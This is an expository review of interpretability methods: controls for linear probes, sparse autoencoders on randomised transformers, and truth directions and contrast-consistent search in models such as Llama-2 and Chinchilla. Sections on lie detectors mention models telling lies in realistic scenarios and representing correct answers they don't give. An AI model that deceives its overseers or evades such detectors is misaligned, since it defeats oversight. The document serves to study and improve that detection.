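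Other recent controls follow the same principle. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shuffles category labels only among words of similar frequency and length, so a probe that relies on those features does just as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how models count letters, tests only on words that never appeared in training. Giving each word a random tag would be pointless there, because a probe couldn't use memorised tags on new words.

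Random labels don't reveal whether a probe can separate two sets of texts because their wording differs. *Excess Separability* (2026) tries to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training by comparing the model's hidden states for two sets of questions. A probe can easily separate the sets if they also differ in wording, so the paper compares the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from the wording alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison by training a probe on short strings of letters from the text instead of hidden states.

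### Properties that go together

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property, but the test can't show that much. If a probe scores 97% on real tags and 71% on random ones, memorizing arbitrary tags can't explain all of its success, so the real tags must follow some pattern in the hidden states. But that pattern may already have been in the starting vectors. When Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's starting vectors through layers with random weights, a linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6. The pattern may also belong to a different property that correlates with the tags, such as meaning. And high selectivity doesn't show whether ELMo uses the pattern.

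Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address correlated properties by turning the probe around. Their encoding probe predicts the hidden states from many properties at once, using linear regression. They record the share of variation in the hidden states that the prediction misses, then leave out one set of properties and see how much that share grows:

$$\text{contribution of } S = \text{missed}(\text{all except } S) - \text{missed}(\text{all})$$

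Suppose word identity alone accounts for 40% of the variation, grammar alone for 25%, and both together for 43%. Grammar contributes only 3 points beyond word identity, and the other 22 could be due to either. An ordinary probe for grammar could be highly accurate by relying on the shared part.

In BERT, leaving out grammar made the predictions worse even when the regression still had a vector for each word, so word identity as those vectors capture it can't fully explain why grammar is decodable. Leaving out the word vectors made the predictions worse by a larger amount. The method also allows different properties to be compared on one scale, which accuracies don't. In a speech model that Shen and colleagues had retrained to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, but leaving the sounds out of the regression barely changed the predictions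 for those layers.

The result for BERT depends on what counts as grammar. Shen and colleagues' grammatical features include parts of speech and depth in the sentence's structure, but also the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT adds a position vector to every token at the start, so position may account for some of grammar's contribution. Leaving out position separately would show how much. A contribution measures how much of the variation a property accounts for, so a property that occupies a single direction in BERT's 768-dimensional space could contribute almost nothing and still determine the output.

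## Sentiment and geography read from randomised networks

A random-label control keeps the language model and changes the labels. Researchers can also keep the real labels and replace the model with a copy whose weights are random. If a probe does as well on the copy, the probe's success can't be due to what the model learned in training. This control matters most when the text itself reveals a property, as place names often do.

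### A map inside Llama-2

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether language models learn anything coherent about the world or only a huge collection of word statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) addressed this question in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* by trying to extract a map from a model. They collected the coordinates of 39,585 places around the world, with separate sets for the United States and New York City, and dates for historical figures, for songs, films and books, and for newspaper headlines. They ran each name or headline through Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates or date from the hidden state of the last token.

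They measured success on held-out names with $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe predicts. A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and about 0 if it always predicts the average.

| | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
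| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did little better, and on some of the sets they did worse.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out a weakness themselves. Suppose Llama-2 has a separate direction for each country but no information about where the countries are. A probe could learn each country's average latitude from the training labels and compute

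$$\text{latitude}(x) = \sum_c m_c(x)\cdot \text{latitude}_c$$

where $m_c(x)$ is 1 if the place is in country $c$ and 0 otherwise. It would put every French town in the middle of France, which is accurate enough for a high score on a world map. The map would then be in the probe and not in the model.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model encodes a real map by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions fell closer to its true location than its own predicted position did, so guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out a country raised the error for its places from 0.071 to 0.164, and leaving out a borough of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, close to guessing. The probes tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong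 distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, because directions for larger regions, such as continents, could produce the same result.

They also found single neurons that tracked place or time. In the smallest model, one neuron's activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books, and fixing that activation at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a work. So at least some information about dates affects the output. But none of these tests compares Llama-2 with a network that has learned nothing.

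### A dead fish in a brain scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scanner measures thousands of spots, and the analysis tested each one separately. If 10,000 spots contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about 500 will pass.

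*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same kind of problem. It lists methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks, including probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods. In its own demonstration, it runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights and averages each sentence's hidden states. Several components of these averages correlate significantly with whether the review is positive (p < 0.05). A probe also predicts sentiment better than chance.

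The correlations, like the salmon's, arise by chance, and correcting for the number of tests is enough to remove them. The analogy is misleading for the probe, because a random network receives the text, whereas the dead salmon received no information from the photographs. The probe's success may therefore not be due to chance. It can detect real information about sentiment in random BERT's hidden states, but it would be a mistake to attribute that information to BERT's training.

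### The test against random networks

The paper's remedy is a significance test. A researcher applies the same method to $B$ random versions of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_b$ is the score on random network $b$. The added ones count the trained network as a member of the group. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be just one more draw, and its chance of ranking first among $B+1$ networks would be $1/(B+1)$. The p-value therefore can't fall below that figure, however large the trained network's lead:

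| Random networks that match or beat the trained one | p-value with 20 random networks | p-value with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.0495 |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.059 |

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, but only if the trained network outperforms all of them. With 100, the p-value is still below 0.05 if four random networks outperform the trained one.

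*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* claims that no artifacts of this kind can remain when the randomisation covers all the weights. That is slightly too strong, because a network with nothing to find would still pass a test at the 0.05 level up to one time in twenty. The risk grows when a researcher tests many layers. The standard version of BERT has twelve, and the usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0042. A test needs at least 239 random networks to produce a p-value that low, so 100 are not enough. The researcher can use fewer by comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network, which replaces the twelve tests with one.

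### Sentiment in BERT

The first of the paper's three experiments used 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random versions of BERT. The researchers averaged each sentence's hidden states, trained a linear probe on each layer, and tested it on unseen sentences. Every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions.

It would be easy to conclude that BERT doesn't encode sentiment, but the experiment doesn't show that. In a random network, the starting vector for "wonderful" is meaningless, but it is the same every time the word appears. Let $r(t)$ be the random vector for word $t$, and let $a$ be the probe's weights. Applied to the average starting vector of a sentence with $n$ words, the probe computes

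$$a\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(t_i)\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a\cdot r(t_i)$$

Each word contributes its own fixed number, $a\cdot r(t)$. Training the probe can make that number positive for "wonderful" and negative for "dull", so the probe in effect counts good and bad words. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so training can in general set these numbers independently for up to 768 words, but not for more. Random layers blur the vectors, but each layer adds its output to its input, so much of the information remains.

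The comparison therefore tests whether sentiment is easier to read from trained BERT than from the words alone. For film reviews, there may be little room for improvement. A small advantage could also go undetected with only 1,000 sentences, and the later layers did show an upward trend relative to the random networks, so the non-significant result doesn't show that the advantage is zero.

A better test would use sentences whose sentiment can't be determined from word counts. "It was good, not bad" and "It was bad, not good" contain the same words, so their average starting vectors are identical and a word-counting probe can't tell them apart. If a probe on trained BERT separated many such pairs and probes on random versions didn't, BERT's training would be the likely explanation. The paper recommends this kind of comparison, using a property that a linear probe can't read from the tokens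 alone.

### Parts of speech and geography

The second experiment repeated the test with part-of-speech tags in 500 sentences, mostly from news reports. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers were more accurate than the random networks. The paper stresses that the other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the starting vectors and remains after passing through random layers. Hewitt and Liang had found the same thing in ELMo.

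In the third experiment, the researchers tested Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model, on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places. They kept its trained starting vectors and randomised only the layers, again 100 times. A probe on the starting vectors alone had an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the vectors had passed through all the random layers. The trained model's last layers scored higher than the random ones by about 25 times the random networks' standard deviation.

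That last figure measures how reliable the difference is, not how large it is. Random networks of the same design can have very similar scores, so even a small gain can equal many standard deviations. The paper describes the improvement as slight.

The paper concludes that Pythia learns to encode space beyond the geometry in its starting vectors. To establish this, the trained layers have to beat 0.45, the score a layer would get by passing the starting vectors on unchanged. Beating the random networks' score of 0.38 isn't enough, because their layers lose some of the information they receive. A stricter test, conditional probing, would check whether adding a hidden state to the starting vectors improves the prediction.

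The place names themselves may also have raised the 0.45. About a quarter of Gurnee and Tegmark's place names originally ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token, where they read the hidden state, would not be the name of a state. The Pythia experiment averaged the hidden states over every token in the name, including "Iowa".

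### How a map gets into word vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that fixed word vectors from GloVe and two similar sets also predict the coordinates of the places Gurnee and Tegmark used. To see what a probe might be using, the researchers measured how similar each place's vector was to the vectors of common words. For some single words, this similarity had a correlation of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude, although none of the words refers to a coordinate. The vectors appear to group places roughly by country and region.

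*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. People tend to mention nearby places together, so how often two place names appear together depends mainly on the distance between them. The paper proves that word vectors trained on such counts arrange places on a curved sheet that resembles a map, and that a linear probe can recover coordinates from it. The same reasoning applies to dates. The predicted shapes also appear in larger language models.

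These results weaken Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast between superficial statistics and a representation of the real world, because word statistics can produce a rough map. Pythia learned its starting vectors in training, so the geography in them counts as encoded, and the results don't show that the map is an artifact of the probe. It is still uncertain how much the layers add. Llama-2's 0.91 is far above Pythia's 0.45, but the models differ greatly in size and the two studies read the hidden states differently, so the gap doesn't measure what Llama-2's layers contribute.

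### What to randomise

Researchers can shuffle the labels, randomise all the weights, or randomise only the layers. Each choice leaves something different in place, so beating it is evidence for a different claim:

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a higher real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The trained network | The hidden states carry some information related to the property |
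| All weights | The text and the network's design | Training made the property easier to read |
| Layers only | The trained starting vectors as well | Trained layers preserve or add more than random layers do |

Suppose a sentiment probe has an accuracy of 0.80 on a trained model, 0.50 with shuffled labels, 0.72 on fully random networks, and 0.77 with random layers over trained starting vectors. With shuffled labels as the only baseline, the model would get credit for 30 points. But 22 of those are available without training the network, and another 5 come from the trained starting vectors. The trained layers add at most 3 points, and some of those may only reflect random layers damaging the information in the starting vectors.

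*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other nulls, including partly trained models and random rotations of the hidden states. A rotation is useless for testing a standard linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate with the vectors and give the same predictions. It would be a sensible null for a claim about single neurons, because it mixes their activations.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

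A probe needs labels for a property that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large collection:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_j$ are the learned directions, and the $z_j$ are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope it corresponds to a concept. There can be tens of thousands of features, so researchers often use a language model to describe each one from texts where it is active. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other texts. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automatic interpretability score.

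Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. Some versions had entirely random weights, while one kept the trained token embeddings. The automated interpretability scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially in the larger models.

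In one control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained layers but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. The high scores on random networks therefore seem to depend on each word having a consistent vector, which also allowed the sentiment probe to count words.

To see what the features responded to, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one's activity was spread over different tokens:

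$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that is active only on "papers" has an $H$ of 0, and one that is equally active on four tokens has an $H$ of 2 bits. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers. In random networks it stayed low, and the examples include features for "papers", "trainers" and "tasks". Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

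Features that respond to a single word easily score well. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the judging model 14 passages, ten chosen at random and four chosen because the feature is active in them. If the feature's description is "the word 'papers'", the model only has to look for that word.

Several researchers made this point in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* when an early version of the paper appeared, blaming the scoring method rather than sparse autoencoders in general. One reply quotes a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The control also produced many single-word features, but Anthropic's researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues largely agree, writing that sparse autoencoders may well find more in trained networks, but that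 a high average score isn't evidence that they have.

Other measurements do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeatedly trained sparse autoencoders from different random starting points. Features from a random GPT-2 again had high interpretability scores, but they did not reappear from one run to the next.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version kept the feature directions at their random starting values, another let them move only slightly, and a third used random patterns to determine when each feature is active. These versions nearly matched fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting labelled concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72).

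The autoencoder could still learn a lot in the version with limited movement. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start. By comparison, two random directions in that model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The versions with fully frozen parts are therefore better evidence that the scores don't require learned features.

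Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the directions but accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. They found the most common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones.

### A null that nothing could beat

Random layers made the geography comparison too easy, but a null can also be so demanding that no real direction could pass. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes such a case from work on moral concepts. The question was whether a given direction lay mostly within a three-dimensional subspace built from mean differences. The measure was the fraction of the direction's length that remained after projecting it onto the subspace.

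As a baseline, Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions that varied in the same way as the model's hidden states. This is normally fairer than drawing from all directions equally, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. In OLMo-3, an open model, 95% of the random directions scored below 0.26, so a real direction at 0.5 would stand out. In Qwen2.5, the corresponding value was 0.92, so even a real direction at 0.9 would not count as unusual.

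The cause was a few very large activations. A single entry accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen's hidden states and 32% in Llama 3.1's, but no entry accounted for more than 1.4% in OLMo-3's. When one entry is far larger than the rest, it almost entirely determines the angle between two vectors. For example, (300, 2) and (250, −3) have a cosine above 0.999, although their second entries have opposite signs. Random directions drawn to match Qwen's hidden states nearly all lined up with the large entry, and therefore with any subspace that had a component along that entry.

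Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to divide each entry by its standard deviation and then recompute both the real and the random directions. If the standard deviations in the example are 200 and 2.5, the vectors become (1.5, 0.8) and (1.25, −1.2), and their cosine falls to 0.31. Another option is to remove every entry that accounts for more than 5% of the variance. The two remedies can disagree. In one comparison, rescaling put the direction of interest closer to the subspace than the control directions (0.20 against 0.10), while removing the large entries put it further away than the controls (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that repairing the null is not enough in such a case, and that the researcher has to measure at a different token or with a different prompt format.

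## Directions that separate true from false statements

Comparisons with random networks and shuffled labels can't reveal a confound that only a trained model represents. Suppose a researcher computes a truth direction from true statements that most people believe and false ones that hardly anyone believes. A trained model may well represent how widely people accept a claim, and the direction could track that instead of truth. It would still classify new examples better than chance and better than directions computed from random networks or shuffled labels. More examples of the same kind would only make the wrong direction more stable. To distinguish truth from popularity, the researcher has to add true statements that few people believe and false ones that many people believe.

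### Eight statements about two cities

In the first four rows of this table, every true statement is affirmative and every false one contains "not". The last four rows don't follow this pattern.

| | Statement | True | Affirmative | City and country match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | Cairo is in Egypt. | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | Paris is not in France. | no | no | yes |
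| 4 | Cairo is not in Egypt. | no | no | yes |
| 5 | Paris is in Egypt. | no | yes | no |
| 6 | Cairo is in France. | no | yes | no |
| 7 | Paris is not in Egypt. | yes | no | no |
| 8 | Cairo is not in France. | yes | no | no |

Suppose a model represents all three properties, each along its own direction, with the three directions at right angles:

$$h = t\,u + a\,v + m\,w$$

The variables $t$, $a$ and $m$ stand for truth, affirmative wording and matching names, and each is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". In rows 1 to 4, the true statements average $u + v + w$ and the false ones average $-u - v + w$, so the mean difference is $2u + 2v$. This direction mixes truth with wording but still classifies all four rows correctly. If $v$ is longer than $u$, it gives row 5, which is false, a higher score than row 7, which is true. Across all eight rows, wording and matching names average out, and the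 mean difference is $2u$.

Leaving out negation altogether creates a different confound. Rows 1, 2, 5 and 6 are all affirmative, and their mean difference is $2u + 2w$, which partly tracks whether the city and country belong together. In a negated statement, matching names make the statement false, so $m = -t$. The dot product with $u + w$ is then

$$t\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2\big)$$

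If $w$ is longer than $u$, the direction ranks false negated statements above true ones, so it does worse than guessing.

### Probes that failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found this pattern in LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama-2, in a version with about 30 billion parameters. They rebuilt a set of probes that two other researchers, Azaria and Mitchell, had trained on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. Few of the statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on a topic left out of the training, and then on negated versions of statements from that topic. These are the accuracies for the fourth-last layer, where guessing gives about 0.5:

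| | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Companies | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

For the last column, the training data also included the original statements from the test topic and negated statements from the other topic. The probes were therefore trained on "The earth orbits the sun", with its label, and on hundreds of sentences containing "not", but they still did little better than chance.

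A probe that had learned nothing useful about negated sentences would score about 0.5 on them. A score of 0.37 suggests that it had learned a property that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones, as matching names do. The formula is only a rough guide here because these probes had three hidden layers and weren't linear. The failure is also stronger evidence about the probes than about LLaMA, which might represent truth in a way that the probes didn't learn to detect from their training data.

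### Matched statements and transfer

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) put most of their effort into the data. They used templates to write one set of simple statements about cities ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam") and another about Spanish words ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'"), then made a negated version of each. Another set compared numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), and a matching set used "smaller".

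They also removed less obvious clues. If most true statements about cities ended in "China", a probe could learn to associate that word with truth, so they made each country appear as often in false statements as in true ones. For statements that join two claims with "and", they made each claim true independently with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so that the whole statement is true half the time.

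For each set of statements, the researchers took the difference between the mean hidden states of the true and false ones, measured at the full stop, and compared this direction with other probes. In the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, probes trained only on number comparisons in both forms were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. The two sets share neither a topic nor a sentence pattern, so a direction tied to either would not have transferred.

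The probes might have been detecting probable text rather than truth, since true sentences are usually more predictable than false ones. For the statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model gave the text. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because a model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained further probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claim. These did well on the Spanish translations, where the correlation was 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where it was negative. Predictability therefore can't account for the truth probes' results on negated statements.

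In Marks and Tegmark's intervention tests, it is harder to rule out that the direction tracks how likely text is instead of whether it is true. Adding the truth direction to hidden states made the models label false statements as true, but so did adding the mean difference between likely and unlikely text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the likely-text direction had 70% of the effect of actually changing a statement from false to true, compared with 77% for the truth direction computed from city statements. They ran these tests only on the Spanish translations, where truth and predictability nearly coincide.

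### Truth and polarity as two dimensions

In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities did not always separate in the same direction as their negations. The two directions were opposite in early layers, at right angles in middle layers, and aligned in later layers.

The model of the eight statements can produce all three patterns. True and false affirmative statements separate along $u + w$, and true and false negated statements separate along $u - w$. The dot product of these directions is $\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2$, which is negative while the signal for matching names ($w$) is stronger than the signal for truth ($u$), zero when they are equally strong, and positive once the truth signal is stronger. Marks and Tegmark suggest much the same explanation, with "close association" in place of matching names.

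In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) based a lie detector on this. They describe a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction for truth in general and one whose sign flips between affirmative and negated statements, like $u$ and $w$ above. They report that their classifier had an accuracy of 94% on simple statements and 93.8% on lies that a model told in 52 realistic scenarios.

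This explains why the old probes failed on negated statements and corrects the fault, but it doesn't establish that the general direction is a basic feature of the model. That direction could itself combine several properties that no test has yet separated, just as $u + w$ looked like a truth direction until researchers tested it on negated statements.

The more recent *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found no need for a second dimension in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. It reports that a single direction separates true from false statements about facts the model has learned, and that adding dimensions doesn't improve the separation. The single direction's AUROC was 0.795 on CounterFact, a set of factual claims. The two findings may be compatible. CounterFact contains claims such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish", and if nearly all the statements are affirmative, $u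 + w$ works as well as $u$ and a second dimension doesn't help.

### Searching for truth without labels

All these methods need statements that people have already labelled, which is a serious limit if the aim is to learn what a model knows when people can't judge its answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which replaces the labels with the logical constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

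It starts from yes–no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes each one out twice, as $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and as $x^-$ with the answer "No". The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is the last word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each hidden state into a probability $p$ that the version is true, and training minimises the average over all questions of

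$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Assigning 0.5 to every statement would meet that condition, so the second term favors confident answers by pushing the smaller probability toward zero. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues therefore scored both possibilities and kept the better one, so accuracy can't fall below 50%.

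Across ten datasets and five models, the direction's average accuracy was 71.2%. The models' own answers, corrected for bias toward particular labels, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. The direction also transferred between tasks. When trained only on product reviews, it averaged 71.8% on other datasets.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model represented some correct answers it didn't give. The drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from imitation of the errors, since Burns and colleagues note that the models behaved much the same when the earlier answers were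 correct.

### The loss fits any property

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth. Take any yes–no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. Its loss is

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

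No probe can do better, so the loss gives no reason to prefer truth to animals.

The proof does not establish whether a linear probe could find such a solution in a real model, which has to be tested by experiment. The probe could find one only if the property moved the two hidden states of a pair in opposite directions. If mentioning an animal moved both the same way, both probabilities would rise and the loss would increase.

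In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on film reviews, using DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Each pair of prompts called the same review positive in one version and negative in the other. With ordinary prompts, the method identified with high accuracy whether the review was actually positive. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompt pairs, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. They trained the probe 50 times from different random starting points, and in a substantial number of runs it identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two simpler unsupervised methods also detected the word instead of the sentiment. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the model's representations still contained information about sentiment.

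Real data is unlikely to end in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next used an opinion as the distractor. When the prompt contained "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's view rather than the review's sentiment. They concede that the probe may have detected only whether the last word matched the word in Alice's opinion.

A further experiment avoids that problem. In a few examples, Alice sorts texts by topic but always mislabels those about companies, "because she doesn't like capitalism". On new texts about companies, for which the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion, almost half of the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. Those runs remained accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic, so this result is less general than the one with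 planted words.

Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that contrast-consistent search can learn a distractor that nobody deliberately added to the data. They trained a probe with this method on plain statements and their negations, and in the fourth-to-last layer of LLaMA the loss fell to 0.003 but accuracy was only 57%. The probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it had learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average did not prevent this. It largely would have with a linear probe, because both groups then have the same average projection, but this probe had a hidden layer of 100 units, which could use other differences between the groups.

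### Replies to the planted words

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the failures to a hidden assumption that truth is the most prominent difference left in a pair after the averages are subtracted. When the distractor is known, a researcher can simply subtract separate averages for the "Banana" prompts and the "Shed" prompts, which removes the effect of the word as well as the label. But if the distractor is popular belief, subtracting separate averages for statements that people accept and statements that they don't would also remove much of the difference between true and false, because most statements that people accept are true.

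Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model behave like truth, so a researcher could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts text from the web benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe. If those beliefs are consistent, adding more rules of logic to the loss would not exclude the features that represent them. This seems right to me as an argument against relying on the loss alone, but the experiments don't measure how many such features a model has.

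### Changing the polarity and the wording

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested contrast-consistent search on 16 models with pairs of harmful and safe statements. In some pairs, one statement negates the other. In others, the two express opposing views in different words. Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four probabilities per pair. A contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

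$$\text{CI} = p(\text{safe, yes})\,p(\text{harmful, yes}) + p(\text{safe, no})\,p(\text{harmful, no})$$

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the index differed by only 0.073 on average between the negated pairs and the set that included reworded pairs. When the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", the index changed by 0.322. The results therefore depend on "not" itself rather than on the presence of any extra word.

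A low index, however, has the same weakness as the original loss. A probe that only detected "not" could accept every affirmative statement, reject every negated one and score a perfect 0. But "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so such a probe would be right only about 53% of the time. In the larger models, 28% of layers reached an accuracy of at least 75%, which is evidence that the probes there did not rely only on "not". Even in those layers, the direction may track what is acceptable to say rather than what is true, because the labels were "harmful" and "safe".

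### Correct answers and mere answers

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) looked for a narrower property, whether a sentence agrees with the text before it. They gave a model an article and a summary, and trained a linear probe on its hidden state at the final full stop to predict whether the summary contained an unsupported claim. The probe's F1 scores on two sets of news articles were 0.97 and 0.99, and a probe trained on one set worked nearly as well on the other. On short stories whose last sentence contradicts the plot, such as one where a bald man goes for a haircut, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.66 for a measure of word overlap.

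The news scores may be partly due to how O'Neill and colleagues made the data. A language model wrote the summaries, following instructions either to stick to the article or to add a plausible false detail. A probe could pick up traces of the second instruction, and training it on one news set and testing it on the other wouldn't reveal this, because both sets were made the same way. A stricter test would keep each summary unchanged and edit the article, so that the same sentence is supported in one example and unsupported in the other.

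In Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), *Correctness Is a Direction*, the choice of comparison group decides what the direction measures. The researchers computed one direction by subtracting hidden states for questions with no answer from those with the correct answer. For another, they subtracted the average for wrong answers. They then used each direction to choose among the options in a multiple-choice science test. These are the percentages correct, where guessing gives about 25%:

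| | Model's own probabilities | Correct minus no answer | Correct minus wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 35.0 | 26.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 35.1 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 44.4 | 27.6 | 66.5 |

The direction from unanswered questions was far more consistent across examples, but it mostly reflected the presence of an answer. Subtracting wrong answers cancels that part because they also contain an answer.

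Even the better direction was specific to its task. In Qwen, the direction from science questions raised accuracy by only 4.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while a direction from TruthfulQA's own examples raised it by 41.5 points. The cosine between the two directions was close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models have separate directions for different kinds of correctness. They cite Orgad and colleagues (2025), who found that truth probes transfer between similar tasks but not between dissimilar ones.

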